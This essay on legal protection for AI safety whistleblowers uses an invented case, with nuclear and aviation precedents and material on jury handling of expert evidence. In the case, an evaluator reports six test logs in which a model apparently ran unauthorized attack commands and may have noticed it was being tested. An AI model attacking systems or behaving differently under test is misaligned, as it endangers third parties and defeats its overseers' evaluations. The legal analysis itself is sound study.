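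They present this as good practice for whistleblower law in general, but their description of the AI industry also supports it. They write that people outside the companies rarely understand the technology, so employees are much better placed than regulators to notice risks. If that is right, an outsider's failure to see a danger in the logs is poor evidence that the danger isn't there.

Under the peer standard, another experienced evaluator can read the logs from the invented case and testify that she would have been worried too, so the first evaluator does not have to explain what she saw in terms an outsider would understand.

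Two specialists may share a prejudice and mistake it for a skill. Sometimes this can be checked. Suppose somebody mixes the six disputed logs with six others known to result from a broken test environment, removes the labels, and asks outside evaluators to separate the two sets. Someone guessing would get all twelve right about once in 924 attempts. Evaluators who did it repeatedly would have shown that they can see a real difference, even if they can't describe it. Some fault other than an attack might still have caused the six disputed runs, but the evaluator's trained sense would no longer look like a hunch.

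Ganz and Koch ask what the peer *would* believe, which is less generous than it looks. As with the observer test, asking what the peer *could* believe would serve employees better.

### More from experts, less from juniors

Judging people against peers with the same expertise requires the most checking from experts, whose warnings are the most valuable. A senior evaluator should recognize a common fault in the test environment, while a colleague three months into the job might reasonably mistake it for an attack. If both report a concern based on the same six runs, the junior evaluator could keep her protection while the senior one loses hers. A senior evaluator who knows this has a reason to delay her report and run more tests.

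Expecting such checks is often sensible. Waldon only had to read some public filings. But an evaluator may need computing time and her manager's permission to repeat a test, and the company controls both. A decider who follows *Allen* should therefore consider which checks the evaluator could have made, as well as which ones an expert would have wanted.

Contractors often see less of a company than its employees do, so a reasonable person in their circumstances would have less information. An outside tester who receives a model for two weeks, without the developer's earlier results, should not lose her case because those results would have reassured her. This leniency does not help people the law does not cover, such as contractors under SB 53. The federal bill is broader, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it leaves out researchers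 employed by independent evaluation organizations, which often test developers' models under unpaid partnerships. These researchers may be among the first to notice that a developer has published only its flattering results.

### Choosing the peer

Waldon had a degree in management accounting and a license, and accountants could see from the bulletin which documents it covered. Korashi belonged to a medical specialty with its own professional college. AI safety has no license and no agreed course of training from which a court could learn what a competent evaluator should know.

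The field also includes several kinds of specialist. An interpretability researcher studies the computations inside a model, a security engineer protects computer systems from intruders, and a biosecurity evaluator tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The security engineer may be the best judge of whether the commands in the six logs would have worked against a real company. The interpretability researcher may be better at finding out whether the model had registered that it was in a test. Although all three have "a similar level of expertise", the biosecurity evaluator may not be able to judge either question.

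In a lawsuit, the company will therefore propose a peer who would have spotted the broken test environment, and the employee will propose one who would have been as worried as she was. The choice of peer can decide the case. If the decider gives the peer every detail of the employee's background, including her years of worrying about AI, the peer becomes a copy of her and the test loses its objective half. If the decider describes the peer only as an educated person in the technology industry, the peer is close to the disinterested observer.

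*Sylvester* suggests, though the Board did not put it this way, that the decider could take the employee's allegation one step at a time and ask what someone with her training would know about each one. Neuschafer would be a specialist on the charts and a layperson on securities law. A biosecurity evaluator who reported the six runs would get little credit for her scientific training, but the company could not blame her for missing a fault that only a security engineer would recognize.

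### SB 53's specialists

SB 53 protects warnings of catastrophic risk only when they come from staff who handle such risks. LawAI sees one advantage in this limit, which is that these employees are probably the best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed.

If California courts adopt the peer standard, almost everyone who sues over such a warning will be some kind of specialist and will face the stricter side of the test. The laypeople who would have benefited from the lenient side will have no claim. An employee whose coverage under the law is uncertain will have to stress her responsibility for managing risk to show that she is covered. The company can then argue that someone with that responsibility should have checked more carefully.

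Responsibility also differs from expertise. An engineer who helped train the model might read the six logs better than anyone on the safety team, but SB 53 may not protect his warning if managing such risks isn't part of his job. A security employee whose duties bring her under the law may have no experience interpreting a model's behavior. Whoever judges her concern should compare her with other security staff, not with an imaginary expert in everything SB 53 covers.

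### The evaluator and the office manager

Suppose the evaluator wrote a memo that described the six runs and gave all five reviewers' opinions, and an office manager at the company read it.

The evaluator's peer is a reasonable evaluator with similar experience of such tests. This standard helps her if the logs contain a pattern that evaluators recognize, because it no longer has to be obvious to an outsider. Her two worried colleagues are evidence that trained people could see the pattern, though the three skeptics are evidence that trained people could also see a fault. How she responded to the skeptics' explanation then matters, as it does under the observer test. If evaluators routinely repeat a suspicious run in a clean environment, and she could have done so but didn't, she is in much the same position as Waldon.

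She also needs grounds for believing that an attack could do harm on the scale SB 53 requires. Testing models doesn't make her an expert on how much harm cyberattacks do, so the decider should expect her to know only what a sensible evaluator would know about it. The company may reply that assessing catastrophic risk is her job. Compared with the observer test, her claim is somewhat stronger if her evidence is hard to put into words, but weaker if she skipped a check that her colleagues would have made.

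If the office manager takes the memo to the attorney general as a warning of catastrophic risk, SB 53 will not protect her, because managing such risks is not her job. She would do better to report a breach of the company's published safety framework, if there was one, because that route is open to every employee.

The federal bill would cover her as an employee, and her peer would be a reasonable office manager. Nobody could expect her to rerun the tests or find a fault in the logs, and she could reasonably rely on a specialist's account of them. But she would have read in the memo that three other specialists disagreed, and she could not tell who was right. She could reasonably believe that there was a serious chance of danger. The bill also requires a belief that the company failed to respond appropriately, which she would find harder to justify unless she knew what the company did after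 the review.

The office manager could keep her protection while the evaluator, relying on the same memo, lost hers for skipping a test that only an evaluator could have run. This is fair to both women as employees, because each is expected to act reasonably given what she knew and could do. It is less helpful to the attorney general, who learns nothing from the office manager that is not already in the memo.

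## Labor Department investigators and administrative law judges

If Congress passes the federal AI bill, an investigator at the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints, will be the first official to consider whether the evaluator's belief was reasonable. The bill uses the procedure in section 42121(b) of title 49, which Congress enacted in 2000 for aviation workers. OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* contains the text of that section. A claim under SB 53 would go to a California court.

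### From complaint to court of appeals

The employee has 90 days from the punishment to complain. OSHA first checks whether she has alleged enough, in her complaint and interview, to justify an investigation. eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (2003) requires her to allege that she made a protected report, that the employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then treated her badly, and that the circumstances suggest a connection. Dismissal soon after the report is normally enough to suggest one. OSHA hears no experts at this stage, so it is unlikely to reject a belief about a technical danger unless the belief looks absurd on paper. The employer has 20 days to respond, and can prevent an investigation by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her even without the report.

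OSHA is supposed to finish investigating within 60 days of the complaint. The investigator collects documents and statements, gives the employer a chance to answer them, and decides whether there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the employer retaliated. SB 53 uses the same phrase for the grounds an employee needs, but here it describes how sure the investigator must be.

If OSHA finds for the employee, it can order the employer to take her back, and the order takes effect immediately even if the employer objects. There is an exception if the employer shows that she is a security risk, which an AI company could try to argue about almost anyone with access to an unreleased model.

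Either side then has 30 days to ask for a hearing before an ALJ. If neither does, OSHA's findings become final and no court can review them. The ALJ hears the case from the beginning and does not have to defer to OSHA's conclusions. The Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* include the case of a pilot whose entries in maintenance logbooks had grounded some of the planes he flew. OSHA dismissed his complaint, but an ALJ awarded him $196,005.27 in back pay, and the employer appealed.

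Appeals go to the Administrative Review Board, which accepts the ALJ's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, even if its own members would have found otherwise. It does not defer to the ALJ on questions of law. In a case described by the National Law Review, an ALJ ruled that Bondurant, a Southwest Airlines employee, had not made a protected report when he complained about unsafe cargo, including a box of lithium batteries. The Board vacated the ruling and sent the case back. The Secretary of Labor may review the Board's decisions. The losing side has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review a final order, and that court also defers on the facts.

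The administrative law judge is the only decision-maker on this route who normally hears the experts in person, and later reviewers will usually accept the judge's view of them.

### The exit after 180 days

The aviation procedure provides no way to move a case to a trial court. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the employee, but not the employer, can take the case to federal district court if 180 days have passed without a final decision and she did not cause the delay in bad faith. Either side can then demand a jury.

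*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a brief from four advocacy groups, recommends the exit because its writers think OSHA handles aviation complaints too slowly. But the employee could probably use it even if officials met every deadline. OSHA may take 60 days, a party may wait 30 days before objecting, and the Board may take 120 days after the ALJ's proceedings end, for a total of 210 days without the hearing. In practice, an ALJ would decide a contested case only if the employee chose to stay in the Labor Department process.

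An evaluator has to complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. The bill allows years for the lawsuit, but a 90-day deadline taken from another law appears to apply to the complaint. If she spends four months looking for a lawyer, she could lose the right to do either.

### How an ALJ hears an expert

Formal rules of evidence do not apply at the hearing, so the ALJ can admit hearsay, but the ALJ can exclude evidence that is immaterial, irrelevant or unduly repetitious. The ALJ can also hear an expert before deciding how much weight to give the testimony, whereas a federal judge in a jury trial has to decide first whether the expert's methods are sound enough for the jury to hear about them.

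However, the ALJ cannot refuse to hear relevant technical evidence. The Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2007) summarizes *Timmons v. Mattingly Testing Services* (1996), in which an ALJ refused to hear testimony about the handling of radioactive isotopes and the inspection of bridge girders because he thought it irrelevant. The Board held that this was a mistake because the judge needed "at least a superficial understanding of the fields of radiography and welding inspection" to understand the witnesses.

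By contrast, in *Cox v. Lockheed Martin Energy Systems* (2001), also in the digest, employees offered documents to show that the company had covered up widespread contamination. The Board thought the documents had little bearing on whether the company had chosen the employees for layoff in retaliation. Technical evidence is relevant if it helps explain what the witnesses did and why, but the hearing isn't a general inquiry into the employer's safety.

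There is no jury, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires the ALJ to make findings, with reasons, on every material issue. The Department of Labor's *Nuclear & Environmental Whistleblower Digest* lists a ruling that the findings must explain how the judge resolved conflicts. An ALJ who prefers one expert should therefore write down why, for instance because that expert read all the logs while the other read a summary. The Board can then see if the reason is a bad one. Where the only issue is whether the employee's belief was reasonable, the ALJ may not need to prefer either expert.

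### Broken screws at Watts Bar

Curtis Overall managed the ice condenser at Watts Bar, a nuclear plant that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was building in Tennessee. If steam escapes in an accident, it passes through the condenser's ice and condenses, which keeps the pressure from breaking the containment vessel around the reactor. Watts Bar had three million pounds of ice in 1,944 baskets, each 48 feet high and made of sections screwed together. In April 1995 Overall found 171 screw heads and 32 whole screws in a tank that collected the meltwater.

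The Administrative Review Board's *Overall v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2001) describes how experts assessed the failed screws. On June 2 TVA's laboratory listed seven probable causes, including stresses above the design limits and cracks already present when the screws arrived from the manufacturer. TVA withdrew that report on June 14 and five days later issued a version that omitted the seven causes and a picture of cracks in unused screws. On June 22 Westinghouse, which had supplied the screws, declared the system operable. Using a statistical projection that assumed screws went missing at random, it concluded that the baskets would probably hold if at least 10 of every 12 screws remained.

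Overall testified that Westinghouse had ignored the cracked screws, and that nobody knew how many were missing because TVA had never sent a camera in to look.

A rough calculation, using figures from the decision but not Westinghouse's own method, shows why this mattered. With five rings to a basket and 12 screws to a ring, the system had about 117,000 screws, and Overall had found 203 of them, or 0.17%. If these were the only ones missing and had failed at random, the chance that at least one ring had lost three or more was about 1%. If ten times as many were missing, about ten rings would probably have fallen below the limit. If the failures came from a bad batch of screws installed close together, 203 could have put as many as 67 rings below the limit. Unlike the projection, a camera could have shown which of these was true.

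The ALJ ruled for Overall on April 1, 1998. TVA did not dispute that his report was protected, so the judge did not have to decide whether his belief was reasonable, only why TVA had transferred him, laid him off and refused to rehire him. The danger still mattered, because a serious fault gave TVA a motive. The judge found that a proper inspection could easily have shut the plant for six to 12 months.

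He did not resolve the metallurgical question. He found that TVA had closed its file on the screws without taking corrective action and had wrongly claimed that the baskets were inaccessible. He believed Overall, whose account was detailed and consistent, over managers whose explanations kept changing. He did so despite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) approval of the ice condenser in November 1995, which had not mentioned the screws.

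In June 1998 the NRC investigated and largely confirmed Overall's account. It later concluded that TVA had been slow to follow up on a cracked screw and had willfully closed the file without getting the evaluation it had promised. The Board upheld the ALJ's decision in 2001, and a federal appeals court later did the same.

This is good evidence that an ALJ can reach a sound view of a technical dispute before the regulator does. However, the judge had some help, because a Michigan plant had reported missing screws in its own ice condenser that February, and he admitted the report into evidence after the hearing. The case was also easier than many because TVA had altered a laboratory report, which a judge can find suspicious without knowing metallurgy.

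### A pilot and a technician

In *Hirst v. Southeast Airlines* (2004), summarized in the Department of Labor's *Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century Whistleblower Digest* (2008), a pilot questioned an increase in his aircraft's maximum weight from 105,000 to 108,000 pounds. A captain assured him the new figure was correct and, when the pilot asked for the paperwork by fax, told him to fly without it. The pilot refused, and the ALJ found that the airline had fired him illegally. A judge can see why a pilot would want a document before taking off with 3,000 extra pounds, even if the judge couldn't calculate the limit.

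Michael Leon, a technician at Securaplane, lost his case. The company made battery chargers for the Boeing 787. According to Nextgov's *A 2006 battery fire destroyed Boeing 787 supplier’s facility* (2013), a battery exploded while he was running tests in November 2006, and the fire destroyed the company's laboratories and production building. Two months later he complained that the chargers did not match their designs. Securaplane eventually fired him.

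Securaplane and two other companies investigated the fire and narrowed the cause to a faulty cell, earlier damage to the battery, or Leon's failure to connect a cable. The Federal Aviation Administration investigated his complaints and found that the chargers were prototypes and that no 787 carried them. The administrative law judge considered Leon's firing and found that Securaplane had legitimate reasons for it, including his "antagonistic, demeaning, rude, and intimidating conduct." Nextgov says the Labor Department dismissed the case on procedural grounds, but the judge's finding was about the company's reasons for firing him.

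In January 2013 the FAA grounded the 787 after battery fires. Leon told Reuters that he had given material to an accident investigator, as Claims Journal (2013) reported. The grounding didn't show that he had been right about the chargers. Even if it had, Securaplane could have fired him for his conduct.

### Who judges the hazard

In both industries, the Labor Department decides whether the employer retaliated, and a technical regulator judges the hazard. OSHA must notify the FAA of every aviation complaint. The FAA does not decide whether the employee gets her job back, but it can investigate the aircraft, ask for copies of all the filings, and join the case as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers the judge information or argument.

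Nuclear law has a similar arrangement. Under a 1982 memorandum, the Labor Department tells the NRC about complaints and the NRC may give technical help. The NRC took an interest in Overall's case. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant (WBN) Unit 1* (2000), a letter to the NRC, confirms that the NRC had asked for copies of TVA's filings and that TVA had been sending them.

The NRC also punishes companies that retaliate, so its work overlaps with the Labor Department's. TVA dismissed Beth Wetzel, a nuclear engineer who had raised safety and personnel concerns. The Labor Department ordered TVA to reinstate her and pay more than $200,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Labor Dept Rules Tennessee Utility Illegally Fired Whistleblower* (2020). NRC staff also brought a case against TVA. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), an NRC panel threw out most of the alleged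 violations but let the one about her dismissal continue.

The federal AI bill copies the aviation procedure, except that it requires notice to "each person named in the complaint, including the employer", and not to any technical agency. The obvious agency to notify is CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced models. Its staff could probably understand the six logs, but CAISI does not license AI developers and cannot order them to fix a model.

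Congress could at least require OSHA to notify CAISI and let it submit a brief, and the department could sign a memorandum with CAISI like the one it has with the NRC. These steps would give the ALJ some neutral technical help, but nobody would have the FAA's power to keep a dangerous product out of use. Until someone does, people will be tempted to treat the ALJ's ruling on a firing as a ruling on whether the model is safe.

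### The British version

In Great Britain, an employee who loses her job for whistleblowing can bring a claim to an employment tribunal. She must first contact Acas, the public conciliation service, but no government investigator assesses her claim before the tribunal hears it. Like an administrative law judge, the tribunal can hear evidence that an ordinary court would exclude, and it gives reasons for its decision.

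The main difference is that two lay members, who bring workplace rather than scientific experience, may sit with the judge and vote on the outcome. From 2012, a judge normally heard dismissal claims alone, but lay members joined for claims that an employer had mistreated a whistleblower in other ways. Since October 2024, the Senior President of Tribunals has set the rules on panels, and whether lay members sit depends on the kind of claim and what a judge thinks the case needs. An evaluator's claim might therefore be heard by a judge alone or by a judge with lay members.

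Lay members could help decide whether to believe a manager's account of a dismissal, but they would know no more about the logs than the judge does. The claimant can also ask the tribunal to forward her claim to a regulator, though an AI evaluator would still have to find one whose remit covers the danger.

### Experience, reasons and cost

Administrative law judges hear many retaliation cases and learn how employers explain dismissals. In Overall's case, TVA blamed his layoff on a lack of money, although it had budgeted for his job, and then hired contractors who had never worked on an ice condenser. The judge recognized that this suggested a pretext. Experience with such explanations would be just as useful in an AI case, where the company is also likely to say it dismissed the employee for a reason other than the safety concern.

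Written decisions help people who were not in the case. If an administrative law judge rules that an evaluator should have repeated a suspicious run because doing so would have taken only an afternoon, other evaluators can learn what the law requires of them before they report anything.

The hearing can also be cheap and quick. Michael Harding, an aircraft inspector, requested a hearing on April 8, 2011, and had it on May 31, according to the Department of Labor decision. He represented himself against a company with a lawyer. He won, as reported in The Employment Law Group's *DOL Judge Rules in Favor of Aircraft Maintenance Whistleblower*. An employee who wins can recover the cost of her lawyer and experts. If she loses, she may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, but only if her complaint was frivolous or in bad faith.

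The evaluator would need a machine-learning expert, and she would have to pay one before she knew whether she had won. Administrative law judges have long experience with retaliation cases, but that experience includes little about AI. Nuclear and aviation cases usually come with design specifications, official rules and inspection reports that a careful lawyer can compare, whereas the evaluator has 400 test runs and five colleagues who disagree about them.

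### The evaluator before an ALJ

If the federal bill were law, the evaluator's complaint would almost certainly pass OSHA's first check, because the company dismissed her three weeks after her report. The investigator would probably focus more on the timing of the dismissal and the company's reasons for it than on the logs.

Unlike TVA, which conceded the point, the company would dispute at the hearing that her report was protected. The ALJ would apply the peer standard and would have to hear both sides' experts. A sensible judge would ask each expert how the logs would differ depending on whether the test environment was broken. If the evaluator's expert could point to something in the six runs that a broken environment would be unlikely to produce, the judge could find her belief reasonable.

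She would find it harder to show that she reasonably believed the company had failed to respond appropriately, because nothing suggests that it rewrote its reviewers' findings the way TVA rewrote its laboratory report. Her best point would be that the company could easily have repeated the six runs in a repaired environment but didn't, much as TVA never sent in a camera. The company would respond that she could easily have repeated them too, and didn't.

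Overall recommended an inspection in 1995, and TVA took the matter away from him. If the evaluator had asked in writing to repeat the runs and a manager had refused, her position would be similar, and the ALJ could understand that part of the case without knowing anything about AI. Without such a refusal, the ALJ would probably find her belief in the danger reasonable but could well reject her claim that the company had mishandled it.

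She could probably move her case to federal court before the ALJ ruled. If her case depended on a careful explanation of the logs, she would have a good reason to stay with the ALJ, who would have to respond to that explanation in writing.

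## Juries, and the judges who decide which experts they hear

If the evaluator leaves the Labor Department process, a trial judge and a jury replace the ALJ. The judge decides whether her evidence is strong enough for a trial and which experts may testify. If the case goes to trial, the jurors decide whether her belief was reasonable. They probably know nothing about testing AI models, and they do not have to give reasons for their decision.

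### How a case reaches a jury

Under the federal bill, a case can move after 180 days to a court where either side can ask for a jury. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, has the same provisions. It would also protect any disclosure covered by the Whistleblower Protection Act, which contains the disinterested-observer test. A jury might therefore have to apply the disinterested-observer test to one report and the peer standard to another. The sponsors split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

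The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also lets an employee take her complaint to federal court if the Labor Department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, and Congress added a right to a jury trial in 2010. But an evaluator at a public company could use the law only if she had reported something like shareholder fraud, such as the company lying to investors about a model's safety.

In California, she could sue under SB 53 without going to an agency first. The state constitution gives a right to a jury in suits for money damages, and juries regularly hear claims under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the general whistleblower law. A judge alone decides whether to grant an injunction. LawAI notes that SB 53 reverses the burden of proof. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. She still has to prove that her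 belief was reasonable.

A plaintiff in a California court needs to persuade nine of twelve jurors. In federal court, where a civil jury can have as few as six members, she needs to persuade all of them unless the parties agree otherwise.

An arbitration agreement could keep the case from any jury. The U.S. Senate bill would stop employers from using such agreements to block these claims, as Sarbanes-Oxley already does for claims under that act. SB 53 has no equivalent, and a state ban would probably fail. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that federal arbitration law overrode California's attempt to stop employers from requiring these agreements. An evaluator who signed one on her first day might have to argue about the six runs in private, before an arbitrator.

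Some whistleblowers have a right to a jury even when the statute does not mention one. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, warned of technical problems at a plant meant to treat radioactive waste. His employer removed him from the project in July 2010. In *Tamosaitis v. URS* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that the Constitution entitled him to a jury on his claim for money damages. It also reversed a ruling that had ended his case against the company.

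### When a judge can end the case

The company can ask for summary judgment before trial. The judge must then accept the employee's version of any disputed fact and ask whether a reasonable jury could find for her. For the objective half of reasonable belief, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find that a reasonable person could have shared her belief. An employee whose belief was only barely reasonable should still get a trial.

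The Ninth Circuit sent such a case back in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), an opinion by Judge Jay Bybee. Shawn and Lena Van Asdale were in-house patent lawyers at a slot-machine company that had merged with a rival, Anchor Gaming. In 2003 they learned of an old Australian flyer that seemed to invalidate Anchor's most valuable patent. They suspected that Anchor's executives, some of whom now ran the merged company, had hidden it before the merger. They say they raised this with the general counsel on November 24. He decided within three days to remove Shawn from his position, and the company dismissed both of them within a few months.

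The trial judge granted summary judgment. He held, among other things, that no reasonable jury could find that Lena believed there had been a fraud, because she had testified that she hadn't reached a conclusion and wanted an investigation. The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that employees should not have to come close to proving a fraud before suggesting an investigation.

Bybee's court itself held that the couple's suspicion was objectively reasonable. It called objective reasonableness a "minimal threshold requirement". The couple's theory only had to approximate the basic elements of securities fraud, and the company's own executives had supplied much of the evidence. One had called the patent the "Crown Jewel" of the company's intellectual property. The court left a jury to decide whether Shawn's account of the November meeting was true and whether the couple's complaints had contributed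 to their dismissal. A jury later found for the couple.

An AI developer's documents could help an evaluator in the same way. If the company's published safety framework lists unauthorized attacks during testing as a warning sign, its lawyers will struggle to argue that no sensible person would find such attacks alarming.

In *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services* (2022), the Ninth Circuit also sent a dispute about reasonable cause under California law back for trial. Aaron Killgore, an environmental consultant, believed that following his instructions for assessing an Army Reserve project would break federal environmental law.

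Other employees never reach a jury. In *Livingston v. Wyeth* (2008), a training manager at a vaccine plant complained that the company was falling short of federal training requirements and might conceal the shortfall. Two of the three Fourth Circuit judges held that he could not reasonably have believed this amounted to securities fraud, and the third dissented. It seems odd to hold that no reasonable jury could accept a belief when three appeals judges cannot agree whether it was reasonable.

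Christian Nielsen's case ended even earlier, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Nielsen, a fire-safety engineer, had complained that a colleague was improperly approving safety designs. In *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology* (2014), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of his claim because he had not plausibly explained why he thought the practice defrauded shareholders. An AI evaluator who used Sarbanes-Oxley to complain about a dangerous model could easily lose for the same reason.

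Under SB 53, a judge would struggle to rule that no reasonable evaluator could have read the six runs as attacks, since two of the five reviewers did. The company would do better to challenge her belief about the scale of the harm. If she has no evidence linking the logs to harm on the scale the law requires, the judge may end the case. She will probably need an expert to show that link, so a ruling that excludes the expert could decide the case.

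### The test for admitting an expert

In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Since December 2023, the side calling the witness has had to show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
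- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Judges were already supposed to apply this standard of proof before 2023, but the committee that drafted the amendment thought too many of them had admitted weak testimony and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

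Judges usually start with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) when they assess whether an expert's method is reliable. The Supreme Court suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, what its known or potential error rate is, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, and whether the field generally accepts it. These factors are a guide, and an expert can fall short on one and still testify. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must also check the reliability of testimony from engineers and others who rely on experience, and said that the factors will not fit every kind of expertise.

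California courts have their own rules. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's supreme court held that judges must exclude speculative expert opinion. A small dental implant company with annual profits of $101,000 claimed that a botched clinical trial had cost it between $200 million and more than $1 billion. Its expert assumed that the company would have grown to match the industry's leaders. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him. An older precedent, *People v. Kelly* (1976), also requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted in their field.

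### Six runs under the *Daubert* factors

Testing should be the factor that most helps the evaluator. Her expert can ask the court to order the company to provide the logs and access to the model. The expert could then repair the test environment and run the model again, a test that could refute the expert's theory. If the company has deleted the model, the expert would have to rely on the existing logs, perhaps by showing that evaluators can distinguish real attacks from faults without being told which is which.

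Error rates are harder to establish with a small sample. The confidence interval for 6 attacks in 400 runs describes how often the model produced such logs. It doesn't measure how often experts mistake a fault for an attack, which is the error the company would ask about. An expert who classified 20 test logs without a mistake could still have a true error rate of almost 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 5%, the expert would have to classify 59 logs without a mistake. Evaluators could build such a set with little effort by breaking some test environments on purpose, but unfortunately no standard set exists.

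Internal evaluations usually have no outside review, but *Daubert* doesn't require publication. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court gave weight to research that experts had done independently of the lawsuit. The evaluator ran her 400 tests as part of her job, before she had any dispute with the company. Tests that either side commissions after her dismissal will look more suspicious.

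Whether a method counts as generally accepted depends on how broadly the judge describes it. Evaluators commonly run a model many times and read the logs, but they have no agreed rule for how many attacks in a test environment indicate a danger outside it. Under California's stricter rule for new techniques, the expert would do better to present the work as ordinary log analysis than as a new way of detecting dangerous intentions.

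Forecasts are the hardest to get admitted. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of experts whose conclusions went too far beyond the studies they relied on. An expert who went straight from six runs to predicting a billion-dollar cyberattack would have the same trouble. A more careful expert would consider separately whether the commands would work on real systems, what access customers would give the model, and how much damage comparable attacks have done.

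The company may ask the judge to require that experts forecast what the model will do, when the case requires only reasonable cause to believe there is a risk. An expert can instead explain how competent evaluators assess such a risk. That opinion needs a reliable basis in evaluators' practice, but it is easier to defend than a forecast.

### Explaining the field without announcing the verdict

Federal Rule 704 lets an expert give an opinion on an issue the jury will decide, but judges generally don't let experts state legal conclusions. Two Ninth Circuit cases from outside whistleblower law illustrate the difference. In *Hangarter v. Provident Life* (2004), a chiropractor sued her insurer for refusing to pay disability benefits. The court upheld the admission of expert testimony that the insurer had departed from industry standards, because the expert had not told the jury that the insurer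 acted in bad faith, which was the legal question. In *Nationwide Transport Finance v. Cass Information Systems* (2008), the court upheld limits on an expert who wanted to tell the jury how commercial law applied to the dispute.

Whistleblower tribunals without juries have been more relaxed about expert testimony. The Merit Systems Protection Board relied on education experts in White's case, and the Administrative Review Board insisted on technical testimony in *Timmons*. An administrative law judge can ignore an expert's legal conclusion, whereas a trial judge has to worry that jurors will adopt it.

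The evaluator's expert could therefore explain how test environments fail, what failures look like in a log, and why some experienced evaluators would take these six for attacks. The company's expert could explain why others would blame the environment. A judge would probably stop either expert from testifying that the evaluator had "reasonable cause to believe" in a catastrophic risk. It is less certain whether an expert may say that a competent evaluator "could reasonably" have been alarmed, because those words are very close to the legal test under the peer standard.

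### Neutral experts

Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert rather than rely on the experts the parties choose. Both sides can question the appointed expert before trial and in front of the jury. In a civil case, the judge also decides how the parties split the expert's fee.

Judges rarely appoint their own experts. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed federal trial judges and found that about one in five had ever appointed an expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, and more than half of those had done so only once. Many judges did not want to interfere with a system in which each side presents its own case.

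The best-known appointment came in 1996, when Judge Sam Pointer chose four scientists to review whether silicone breast implants caused immune-system disease. He was managing thousands of lawsuits over the implants. Two years later, the scientists reported that the evidence did not support a link. The effort was sensible for thousands of cases, but few judges would spend two years on one evaluator's dismissal.

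A judge can also appoint a technical adviser, who explains the subject in private and does not testify. An adviser could help the judge apply Rule 702 to the logs, but the jury would never hear the explanation, and the parties would have little chance to correct it. Australian courts have popularized another approach, in which the opposing experts testify together and question each other. This makes it harder for them to leave each other's arguments unanswered, but American judges have seldom tried it, and mostly in cases without a jury.

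A neutral expert would be most useful in the evaluator's case if the judge asked which features of the logs fit an attack, which fit a fault, and whether an evaluator could have told the difference on the day she reported. If the judge asked whether the model was dangerous, jurors might treat the expert's answer as the verdict. A neutral expert would be hard to find, because many of the people qualified to answer have worked for an AI developer or hope to.

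### How well jurors follow experts

The most relevant experiment for the invented case is reported in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez. They gave people eligible for jury service a written trial summary in which an expert described his own study. Each participant read about either a sound study or one with a single flaw: no control group, a confound (a second factor that could explain the result), or an experimenter whose expectations might have influenced the result. Participants rated the sound study above the one with no control group, but not significantly above the other two.

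A broken test environment is a confound, and if the participants were typical, jurors will not notice it without help, so the company will hire an expert to point it out. But in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Levett and Kovera found that opposing experts made mock jurors more skeptical of expert testimony in general and did not help them distinguish good research from bad. That skepticism would hurt the evaluator, who has to prove that her belief was reasonable.

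When jurors can't follow an expert's argument, they may rely on the expert's credentials instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed mock jurors a taped trial about whether industrial chemicals had made a worker ill. An expert with excellent credentials was more persuasive than one with modest credentials when the testimony was complicated, but not when it was simple. A company that can hire a famous professor therefore has a reason to keep the testimony complicated. The evaluator's lawyer should want an expert who can explain the six runs in plain English.

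Real juries have advantages over people who only read a summary. Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006), in *Juror Questions During Trial*, studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors can submit questions for witnesses. Jurors submitted 829 questions, and the judges allowed about three quarters of them. Many of the questions tried to clarify what the experts meant or check their reasoning. A juror who can ask whether anyone repeated a test would probably learn more than one who can only listen.

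In Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), judges reported how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials. They agreed with the jury in roughly three quarters of them, and were no more likely to disagree when the evidence was difficult. The study is old, and agreement between judge and jury doesn't prove that either was right. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that juries decide badly whenever a case is complicated.

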